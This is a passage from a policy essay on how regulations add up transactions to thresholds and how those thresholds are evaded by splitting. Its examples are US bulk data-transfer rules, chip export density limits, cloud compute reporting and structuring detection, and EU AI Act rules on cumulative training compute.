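| Other large-scale biological data, such as a survey of the proteins in a person's cells | 1,000 people |
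| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and facial images | 1,000 people |
| Locations accurate to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

A company cannot escape these thresholds by encrypting the data or removing people's names.

Suppose an American company that runs a weather app sells location data to an advertising firm in Shanghai. It sells data on 400 phones in February, 350 in June and 300 in October, and no phone appears twice. Each sale is well below the threshold of 1,000 devices. But the regulation adds together all transactions between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months, so the running total is 400, then 750, then 1,050. The October sale is illegal because it takes the total past the threshold. The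 first two sales remain lawful because the total was below the threshold when the company made them.

The company's reasons for making three sales don't matter. It can break the rule without noticing the total, because the regulation defines "knowingly" to include what a person "reasonably should have known". A company with three invoices to the same customer in its files should have known the total. This duty is stricter than a bank's, which depends on what the bank actually knows.

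If the company had waited until the following March to make the third sale, the February sale would have dropped out of the 12-month window and the total would have been only 650. A long aggregation window discourages this kind of waiting, but how much depends on how quickly the data loses value. Last year's locations are worth much less to an advertiser, or to a spy, than this week's. A genetic sequence is worth almost as much a year later, so a buyer loses little by waiting. The very low threshold for genetic data partly makes up for this.

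The thresholds also count people or devices, not the amount of information about each one. If the company sold a second month of data on the same 400 phones, the count would presumably stay at 400, although the buyer would learn much more about their owners.

### Whose sales count together

The regulation adds up sales only between the same American party and the same foreign one. If the weather company sold its three batches to three unrelated firms in Shanghai, each sale would be counted separately. The same would happen if three American companies each sold one batch to the same firm, even though that firm would end up with data on 1,050 phones.

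Deposits at unrelated banks leave the same gap for much the same reason. The weather company can check its own invoices, but it cannot find out about its competitors' sales. A rule that added up every sale to the Shanghai firm would need a central register. Without one, it would punish companies for sales they could not have discovered.

The regulation does close two related gaps, the first of which concerns ownership. A foreign company is a covered person if countries of concern or other covered persons together own at least half of it. In one of the regulation's examples, a person living in China owns half of a company that fully owns two subsidiaries. One subsidiary owns 20% of a fourth company and the other owns 30%. The fourth company is a covered person because the two stakes add up to half.

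The second gap is resale. An American company that sells bulk data to, say, a European firm must forbid the firm by contract from reselling the data to a covered person. The company must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days of learning of it.

### The separate ban on evasion

The regulation also prohibits any transaction that has "the purpose of evading or avoiding" its other prohibitions. This purpose test is needed mainly because the regulation's definitions leave gaps unrelated to quantity. For example, someone who lives in China normally counts as an American party while visiting the United States, so a data broker could invite a Chinese customer to America, complete the sale there and let the customer take the data home. The purpose test makes that sale illegal. It also covers a company that sends data to its Chinese parent through a shell company.

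None of the five examples that accompany this ban involves splitting a sale to stay below a threshold. The wording seems broad enough to cover the weather company if it postponed its October sale so that the February sale would drop out of the total. But "avoiding" could also describe simply obeying the rule, for example if the company had sold data on 950 phones and turned down the next order because it would take the total past 1,000.

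Justice Blackmun's distinction between separate and artificially divided transactions would also help here. If the Shanghai firm wanted data on 1,300 phones and the seller spread the deliveries over 13 months to stay below the threshold, the seller divided one sale. If the firm only ever wanted data on 950, the seller did not divide anything. This question should arise less often than it does with cash, because a seller has to wait months for earlier deliveries to stop counting toward the total, while a bank customer has to wait only overnight.

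### Why mixed data has a lower threshold

The regulation is stricter about a data set that contains more than one type of sensitive data. Its wording is dense, but it appears to apply the lowest threshold for any type in the set to every type.

A clinic might have health records on 3,000 patients, below the threshold of 10,000, and fingerprints from 200 of them, below the threshold of 1,000. If it puts both in one data set, the threshold of 1,000 applies to the health records too, and the set counts as bulk. Adding the two counts would not have produced this result, because 3,200 is still below 10,000.

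The justification is that one type of data can make another more revealing. Suppose one file shows that a phone is at a particular house at night and at a naval base during the day, and another shows that someone at that address has missed three mortgage payments. A foreign intelligence officer would need both files to learn that someone with access to the base may be short of money and so might take a bribe.

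The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies a similar warning in 2013, when it was encouraging them to publish more of their data. *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013) described a "mosaic effect" that could identify individuals or threaten security. The idea is the same as in the FOIA cases, but agencies had to apply it before anyone asked for the data. They had to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source" before publishing anything potentially sensitive.

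The director of Data.gov, the government's public data site, explained in Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014) that people could recombine large, completely unclassified data sets in ways nobody had foreseen. In January 2025, OMB replaced the 2013 memo with *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), which also covers access to government data. The replacement remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*.

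The 2013 instruction was hard to follow because no agency can examine every public source, let alone those that will appear next year. The Justice Department requires less of data sellers, who have to consider only the data they exchange with the buyer. Two examples in the eCFR illustrate this, both involving MAC addresses, which are numbers that identify devices on a network.

In the first, a company sends a list of names to one foreign party and a list of MAC addresses to a related party. Both lists include the same employee numbers, so anyone with both could match each name to a device. The regulation treats the names and addresses as linked, even though they were sent separately. In the second, a company sends only MAC addresses. The buyer could get matching names from an unaffiliated seller, but the regulation does not treat the addresses as linked, because the company did not supply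 the names.

A buyer's request can also supply the missing information. Suppose a covered person asks for the MAC addresses of devices that have used the Wi-Fi at a fast-food restaurant in a particular government building. The seller's list contains only MAC addresses, but both sides know where the devices have been, so the addresses count as linked to location data. Under the regulation, the result is the opposite for a list of birth dates of people who visited a coffee chain in Washington in a certain month, because knowing about the visit doesn't help anyone work out whose birth dates they are.

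In these examples, a compilation test determines whether the data counts, and an aggregation rule then determines whether there is enough of it to meet the threshold. The lower threshold for mixed data applies without anyone having to show that a particular mixture reveals anything. This makes the rule predictable, but it also covers some harmless mixtures. For example, the 200 fingerprints in the clinic's data set may give a buyer no new information about the other 2,800 patients.

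The regulation excludes data that is already lawfully available to the public, such as in court records. Arvin Quist would have approved, since an adversary could collect that data without help. But the bribery example still applies if the missed mortgage payments appear in a public court file, because a company that sold data on only a few hundred phones could give a foreign government the rest of the information it needs.

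### Why the government began to measure density

Developers train large AI models on thousands of connected specialized chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, began to restrict sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. It used two thresholds, one for a chip's performance and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed below the second threshold, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

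A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test. BIS dropped the threshold for data exchange, so a chip with high enough performance needed a license however slowly it communicated. That left another way around the rule, which Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* describes as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller" chips. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that BIS added a threshold for performance density to prevent this. The formula is:

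performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters

Total processing performance measures a chip's speed as the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

The October 2023 rule put chips into two categories. Mondaq gives the thresholds for the stricter one and Export Compliance Daily those for the lighter one. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, they work out as follows:

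| Total processing performance | Density for the stricter category | Density for the lighter category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Does not apply |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| Under 1,600 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Exporters could ship chips in the lighter category to non-military buyers in China without a license if they first notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

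### What happens when someone divides a chip

Suppose a data center chip has a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters. Its density is 4,800 ÷ 800, or 6. If the manufacturer splits the design into two chips with half the circuits each, each chip has half the performance and half the area, so its density is 2,400 ÷ 400, which is still 6. Splitting the design into any number of equal pieces leaves the density unchanged, because performance and area are divided by the same number.

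| Number of pieces | Performance of each | Area of each (mm²) | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 800 | 6 | Stricter |
| 2 | 2,400 | 400 | 6 | Stricter |
| 3 | 1,600 | 267 | 6 | Stricter |
| 4 | 1,200 | 200 | 6 | Not controlled |

If BIS had used only the threshold of 4,800, the manufacturer could have avoided it by halving the chip. The density threshold keeps the halves and the thirds in the stricter category. The quarters are just as dense, but the rule doesn't cover them because each has a performance below 1,600. Four together still have a performance of 4,800. Real chips would not divide this neatly, because each piece would need its own connections to memory and other chips.

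BIS could have caught the quarters by removing the minimum, but the rule might then have covered small modern chips in ordinary consumer products. It relied instead on small chips being a poor substitute for large ones. A buyer would need 40,000 quarters to match 10,000 of the original chips. She would have to pay for many more connections, and the chips would spend more of their time exchanging data instead of calculating.

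The minimum should therefore be set at the point where combining smaller chips stops being worthwhile, and that point moves as engineers find better ways to connect them. The rule no longer measured those connections directly, because BIS had dropped its threshold for data exchange. BIS had good reason to do so, since a designer could slow the connections and leave the rest of the chip as powerful as before. But connection speed also helps determine whether forty thousand small chips can do the work of ten thousand large ones.

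A manufacturer can also reduce density without dividing anything. Older methods fit fewer circuits into the same area, so a chip with a performance of 2,000 might need 800 square millimeters. Its density would be 2.5, and the rule would not cover it. Density partly reflects how advanced a chip is. A buyer can make up for less advanced chips by using more of them, but this means paying for more silicon and electricity.

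### Computers built from many chips

For computers that contain AI chips, the rule applied the same thresholds to each chip separately. A computer was controlled if it contained chips "any of which" reached the stricter category, so a machine with a hundred quarter chips would not have been controlled, whatever their combined performance.

An older entry on the same list of controlled exports does add processors together. It covers circuit boards designed to combine processors so that their joint performance exceeds a set limit, but exempts boards designed for a family of products whose largest version stays below the limit. Coverage therefore depends on what the manufacturer designed the boards to do together, which officials can learn from the design without investigating the exporter's motives.

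BIS had good reason not to extend this method to every AI chip. A board may have a largest configuration, but a buyer can connect almost any number of AI chips, and may buy them from several sellers over several years. Adding them up would require the same kind of records as the data rule and raise the same difficulty in deciding whose purchases to count together.

Exporters needed a license to send even one chip above the thresholds, so they could not avoid the rule by splitting an order into smaller shipments, and BIS did not need to add shipments together. Export law allows some low-value shipments without a license, but BIS excluded computers containing these chips from that exception.

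### Counting acts or choosing a different measure

The data rule relies on the seller to add up a year of its sales and to know who its customers are. It can fail if the seller waits long enough between sales or the buyer uses several unrelated companies. An official can calculate a chip's density from its specifications, without knowing who is buying it, how many other chips the buyer owns or when the buyer bought them. The exporter's purpose is also irrelevant.

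A rule based on density can keep the best chips from a buyer, but it cannot limit how much computing power the buyer assembles from lesser ones, because density does not measure quantity. The data rule does limit quantity, at least between the same two parties.

Splitting is also much easier for the data seller, who can cut a spreadsheet into three parts in a minute, than for a chip manufacturer, who has to design and produce a new chip. The chip rule is therefore hard to evade by splitting partly because new chips are expensive to design and make. A similar measure would be easier to evade if it applied to a product that was cheap to redesign.

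For data, the counterpart to density is the amount of detail about each person. If the clinic divided its 3,000 patients among ten lists, each list would be shorter, but every patient's record would be just as detailed. The regulation bases the threshold on the type of data, but the threshold is still a number of people, so separate sales have to be added up.

The regulation sets no minimum quantity for data that a seller markets as being about government employees or military personnel. The same is true if the seller describes the data as covering the members of a named organization that admits only current and former service members and their families. A seller gains nothing by splitting such a list, because the regulation applies even to a list with one name.

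## Training runs split across cloud accounts

Export controls can stop a chip at the border, but a foreign company can rent the same chip over the internet. Most AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because few can afford to build a data center large enough to train a leading model.

### Borrowing the banks' rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs. A cloud company would find out who owns and runs the customer, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The company could also cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

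The duty would begin at a threshold of total operations, roughly the number used to train the leading models of 2023. A cloud company can calculate a customer's total from its bills. For example, a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, uses about 10^25 operations. The company would keep a running total, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and finish its checks before the customer reached it. Egan and Heim expected few surprises, because most customers use far less than the threshold, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through sales staff.

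For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the cash-reporting rules for banks. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting, and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim saw this as a warning and expected some AI developers to react in the same way, by breaking large projects into smaller ones.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined whether cloud companies could do this work without reading their customers' code or data. It concluded that, for billing and maintenance, the companies already collect most of the information they would need, including which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much data passed between the machines.

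In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. In early 2024 the department proposed rules on identifying foreign customers and reporting the very large models they trained. Kryś, Sharma and Egan judged in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that work on customer identification was moving too slowly to deal with splitting.

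### Why one provider cannot see the total

Suppose a company trains a model in three stages and rents chips from a different cloud company for each, because the cloud companies have spare chips at different times of the year. Each stage takes 4 × 10^25 operations, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26. If the law requires cloud companies to report training above 10^26 operations, none of the three has anything to report, even though all their records are accurate.

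Cash deposits split among unrelated banks leave the same gap, and investigators still have to notice them even with a ban on structuring. Pooling records would be more practical for computing than for cash because, as Heim and colleagues point out, banks far outnumber the cloud companies that can train a leading model.

But competitors that exchange customer information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that American authorities have allowed companies to share warnings about cyberattacks, and they suggest similar guidance or a new statute for cloud records. Cryptography could also let two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

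Pooled records are useful only if the same customer appears under the same identity everywhere. Egan and Heim therefore propose that cloud companies identify the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer. FinCEN's presumption that separately incorporated companies are independent would work poorly here, because setting up a company costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model.

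Some of the largest developers own their data centers or have close financial ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would make them keep the same records, but acknowledge that such partners have unusually strong reasons to file false reports together. To address this, they suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

### Adding up jobs from several providers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) works out how someone might use the pooled records. Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing workloads to avoid a rule based on training compute.

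The proposal rests on five assumptions. Fewer than ten cloud companies can train a leading model. These companies record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job, and they know who their customers are. They also report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of customers' names. Finally, a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that took much longer would be out of date.

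The assumption about shared reports is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist admit that such reporting only partly exists, and that the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate their rules.

In the method's first step, the cloud company sorts jobs. It may ask the customer what a job is for, and it accepts the answer if it is "training". Otherwise it checks the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between the machines. It labels the job as training if all three are above set thresholds, as potential training if only one or two are, and as something else if none is. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, or the company would overlook the parts of a larger run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24, while the legal threshold is 10^26. Banks that record every deposit of $500 or more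 do so for the same reason.

The next step is to add up one customer's possible training jobs across all the providers. The method adds jobs that ran one after another, because each may have continued the work of the last. It adds jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged a large amount of data, which suggests they were training the same model. It then combines the two kinds. If any sum reaches the legal threshold, someone inspects the customer.

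The method checks every interval between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last, instead of using a fixed aggregation window like a bank's business day or the data rule's 12 months. In the three-stage example, only the interval that covers all three stages reaches 10^26. A longer interval's total is always at least as large as that of any shorter interval inside it, so the shorter ones are needed only because the method also checks speed.

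A cloud company that hosts one of three equal stages of a training run sees only a third of the total computation, but it can still see the run's speed, which splitting the run into consecutive stages does not change. Seferis and Fist propose a speed threshold low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations, that is about 10^18 operations a second. A developer who wanted to finish in 18 months would have to average twice that speed, and would attract attention long before the total computation reached the legal threshold.

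The method needs no fixed window because it assumes that developers are in a hurry. A patient developer could still evade it, but Seferis and Fist accept this because the rest of the field would have moved on by then and governments would have had time to react. Their formal description covers only jobs that are running or planned, so a working version would also need a rule for how long to keep finished jobs on the list.

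### What an alarm would prove

Compute structuring is defined partly by its purpose, but the detection method, like a bank adding up deposits, does not test for purpose. A company that rented from three providers because they had spare chips would therefore also face an inspection.

Some customers who had never trained a large model would too. A legal threshold such as the EU's applies to a model, whereas a cloud company sees customers and jobs. If a firm trained thirty unrelated models one after another, each with 4 × 10^24 operations, its total would also be 1.2 × 10^26. It could pass the speed threshold with about 2,500 of the chips in the earlier example. According to Egan and Heim, even a firm working on a single model may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run needs, because it tries out different versions first.

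Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could clear themselves by showing that they had trained several small models rather than one large one. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to cause them. Accepting false alarms is reasonable if inspections are quick and confidential, but a developer may not want an official looking at a model it hasn't announced.

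Seferis and Fist analyze scenarios on paper and argue that their method would catch each one. They did not test it in a field trial or on a cloud company's records, so they have no measured error rate, and nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise.

In laboratory tests of the sorting step, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, though they did much worse on some of the workloads they had deliberately disguised. At 98.2% accuracy, a cloud company sorting 10,000 jobs would get about 180 wrong. Heim and colleagues had warned that an error rate of 5% might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator. The tests did not cover the harder step of deciding whether separate jobs belong to the same model.

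A trial of that step would need willing participants but no new technology. Several cloud companies could pool a year of records, and some of their customers could tell the testers which jobs had gone into which model. Analysts without that information would then apply the method. The testers could count how often the analysts correctly connected jobs from the same model and how often they added unrelated ones.

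Even an accurate method would depend on the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now might need only 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a threshold that stayed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. Inflation has had the opposite effect on the cash threshold, which now covers deposits of lower real value.

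In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes a reason to raise the threshold. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, including start-ups that legislators did not mean to burden. Officials could therefore have good reasons to lower the threshold and to raise it at the same time.

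Seferis and Fist also concede that their method does little about open-weight models. People can cheaply remove the safety training from a released model, and a method designed to detect expensive training runs will miss such a small one.

### When the machines no longer need to be together

The method uses the data that simultaneous jobs exchange to identify them as parts of one run. The machines training a large model normally exchange so much data that developers put them in the same building. Researchers have been trying to reduce this traffic, mostly for reasons unrelated to regulation. One site may not be able to get enough electricity for a large training run, and start-ups and universities would like to combine their spare chips.

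Kryś and colleagues report that newer training methods have often cut communication, by as much as 500 times. Start-ups have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, though the models did worse on tests than others of similar size. OpenAI and Google have trained leading models across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues think regulators would find it hard to detect a run divided among cloud companies unless the companies shared information.

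In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that splitting a training run could also defeat customer identification, because people can see from a published threshold how much computing they can use at any one facility without a check. He had doubts about how far developers could take this, since nobody knew when he wrote whether they could train a model across data centers with different owners or types of chip. But he expected progress, because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it.

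Seferis and Fist reply that a leading model is so large that the traffic would be noticeable even after a thousandfold reduction. They add that the experiments they knew of used models with at most a billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues describe models ten times that size, which weakens the second point. The first point is stronger, but Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a model could train with almost no communication. It would also become less useful if training across several sites became routine, because traffic between data centers would no longer be unusual.

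Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from a simulation that distributed training could undermine compute thresholds, and recommended chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections. These measures rely on a point that Kryś and colleagues also make, that training in many places doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Somebody still has to buy, install and maintain the chips. None of the measures depends on network traffic.

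MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) applies this reasoning to the institute's proposed treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. Governments would register every group of chips above a small size. The draft already treated chips in different places as one group if their owner had connected them to work together, but MIRI admits that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". It has therefore added a limit on the chips' total memory to the existing limit on their speed, much as American export officials added a density limit to their performance limit. MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret training run. The limit would also spread the run over more sites, so more technicians would know about it and might report it.

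MIRI thinks such a run is highly unlikely to stay secret, but its assessment assumes a treaty led by the United States and China, with inspectors who can visit suspected sites. No current law provides for anything close to this. Governments could also monitor smaller groups of chips, but according to *The Closing Window* (2026), this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

Mueller, a scholar quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), takes the most skeptical view. He says that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and argues that governing it would require control over all such computing, which is unrealistic. That is a fair objection to a rule covering every computer, but the cloud proposals cover only the largest customers of a few companies. They would have to expand towards the control Mueller describes only if developers could train leading models across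 many small sites. A government could begin with pooled cloud records, since the companies already hold most of the data, and register chips later if leading models started to come from somewhere else.

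## What the EU AI Act counts when models are combined

A cloud company can tell from its bills how much computing a customer rented, but not how much of it counts toward a particular model. Lawmakers have to decide that, and it is hardest when a developer builds one model out of others. The European Commission enforces this part of the EU AI Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it counts the computing.

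### How the presumption works

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider has some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it, protect it from theft, report serious incidents, and keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. An open-source license doesn't remove these duties.

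The Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that they do if the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Because providers plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking the total.

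This is an aggregation rule, so the developer's reasons for training in stages don't matter. But crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that the model matches the most advanced ones, which the provider can try to rebut by submitting benchmark results or other evidence with its notification. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. A provider cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because installing safeguards is one of them.

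The Act explains "cumulative" only briefly. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's introductory text, the term covers all computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training (the long first stage of training), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The guidelines give more detail. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They interpret the Act as it stood in July 2025. The Digital Omnibus amendments have applied since July 27, 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes them as an attempt to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other rules.

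### What goes into the total

As a general rule, a provider must count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then deal with particular uses of compute:

| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's own parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
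| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a parent model (a "teacher") for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers during training | No |
| Tests that only diagnose the model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |
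| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The Commission says that the list of exclusions may change as technology does.

Synthetic data is material that a model generated, such as practice problems with worked answers. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed the other 90 to choose the best. The compute behind public synthetic data doesn't count, because a provider may be unable to distinguish that data from everything else on the internet. Whether the compute behind a text counts can therefore depend on whether anyone has published it.

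In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended not counting any of the computing used to generate reusable synthetic data. They did not want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it, though they acknowledged that recital 111 pointed the other way. The Commission's rule seems to treat both companies alike as long as the data stays private. But a buyer would have to learn from the seller how much computing went into the data, including the samples the seller threw away.

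Because experiments are excluded, a developer's bill from a cloud company can be much larger than its model's total.

Providers can estimate the total from the chips they used and the running time, as a cloud company would, or from the model's design. Running a typical language model on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

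training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

The Commission accepts any method if, in the provider's best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold, without breaking the rules. The choice of method can also determine whether a model near the threshold counts as above it. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed on average by a factor of about 1.4, which is more than the permitted margin. They wanted providers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean.

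### Four models and four different totals

Suppose a company trains four models separately, using 4 × 10^24 operations for each. It merges them and trains the merged model with another 10^24. The company must count the training behind all the weights it combined:

4 × (4 × 10^24) + 10^24 = 1.7 × 10^25

None of the four models came close to the threshold, but the merged model is well above it. Even if its figure were 30% lower, it would still be over the threshold at 1.19 × 10^25.

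The sum probably overstates what the merged model can do. Erben and colleagues report that merging brings diminishing returns, so capabilities grow more slowly than the total compute. They also worry that counting all the compute could discourage a useful technique, since some developers routinely merge parallel branches of a training run. The company could use the same evidence to rebut the presumption, by showing that its merged model doesn't match the capabilities of the leading ones.

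The total is lower if the four models share a base model. Suppose the company first trained a base model with 3 × 10^24 operations, made four copies, and trained each copy on a different subject with another 10^24 operations. Each model still took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but the company trained the base only once. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding the separate training of each model. The merged model's total is then (3 + 4 + 1) × 10^24 = 8 × 10^24 operations, so there is no presumption. The guidelines have no explicit rule for shared bases, but it would be strange to count the same operations four times.

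If the base took *b* × 10^24 operations and each model's total stays at 4 × 10^24, the merged model's total is (17 − 3*b*) × 10^24. With a base of 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold again. The merged total therefore depends on the models' history, which an official could not learn from the four individual totals.

If the company uses the four models as teachers instead of merging them, and trains a new student model on their outputs with 10^24 operations, the 1.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teachers no longer count. The company must still count the compute that the teachers used to generate private training data. If each teacher is the same size as the student and the student sees each token once, generating the data takes about a third as much compute as training the student, because generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training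 on it takes six. The total is then about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. If the company discards nine of every ten samples, the total rises to about 4.3 × 10^24.

The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teachers' training. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to measure how much of any auxiliary model's training compute ends up as better data for another model. But it is just as hard to measure how much each of four merged models contributed, and the Commission counts all of their training compute.

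Finally, the company could keep the four models separate and use software to send each question to the model best able to answer it. The guidelines contain no rule for adding these models' totals together, so each model's total remains 4 × 10^24.

| What the company does with the four models | What counts | Total | Presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges them and trains the result further | All four, plus the further training | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
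| Merges four descendants of one base (3 × 10^24) and trains the result further | The base once, the separate training of each, and the further training | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Uses them only as teachers | The student's training and the generation of private data | About 1.3 × 10^24, or more if the company discards samples | No |
| Uses them side by side | Each model separately | 4 × 10^24 each | No |

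Erben and colleagues also advised against adding up the compute of models that people use side by side. Sharing out questions among models changes no parameters, and they think a group is unlikely to have "high-impact" capabilities if none of its members does. That is doubtful when the members have different strengths. Suppose each of the four models scores 80% on its own subject and 40% on the other three, for an average of 50%. If the software always picks the right model, the group scores 80% on everything. A leading model with an average of 70% would then beat every member on average but lose to the group. Real models would have to be tested to see whether they differ this much, because adding up their compute would not show it.

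Some developers combine separate models into a larger one, called a mixture of experts, in which only some parts are active at a time. For models assembled this way, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest member's compute. They admit that a developer could then leave a great deal of compute uncounted by making one member slightly larger than the others, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The Commission's stricter rule covers existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, so every member's compute would apparently count.

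### When somebody else changes the model

Everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins counts as work on the same model, even after release. There is no fixed period for adding up this work, so ten small updates over three years all go into the total. Work a contractor does for the provider counts too, just as a bank adds together deposits by two couriers working for one owner. If several organizations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider.

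Other companies that modify a model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, stresses that this test never applies to the original provider, whose changes always count as part of the same model.

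If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modification meets the test when it uses more than 10^25. The modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, and the company must notify the European Commission. If the original had no systemic risk, a new provider normally only has to document its changes and the data it added. The Commission set the test high so that most people who fine-tune models would not have a provider's duties.

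If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission replaces the missing figure with a legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, another company could normally use about 2.7 × 10^24 to modify it before becoming a provider. If the developer kept the training figure secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^22, eighty times lower.

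The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive outside modifications. Suppose a company fine-tunes that model of 8 × 10^24 operations with another 2.5 × 10^24. The modification took 31% of the original compute, so the company is not a provider, yet the model's total compute is now 1.05 × 10^25 operations. The original developer didn't do the extra work and seems to have no new duty, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission.

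A year later the company fine-tunes the model again with the same amount of compute. If the Commission looks at each round separately, the second is also below a third, but if it adds them, they come to 62.5% and the company is the provider of a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The case for adding them is strong, because the underlying question is whether the company has significantly changed the model, and two rounds of training can do that as well as one. Adding rounds by two unrelated companies would be harder to justify, since the second may not know what the first did. The data rule avoids this problem by adding only sales between the same two parties.

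The test is also awkward for an outsider who merges models. Suppose four unrelated companies each published one of the four models in the earlier example, and a fifth company merged them and added 10^24 operations of its own. That added training equals 25% of the compute used for any one model, and about 6% of the compute used for all four. If only the added training counts as the modification, the fifth company is not a provider, and nobody has to count the combined total of 1.7 × 10^25 operations. But an official could instead treat one model as the original and the other three as part of the modification, which would then have taken more than three times as much compute as the original. The Commission promises a case-by-case assessment in its guidelines but gives no example of this situation.

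### The gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos found

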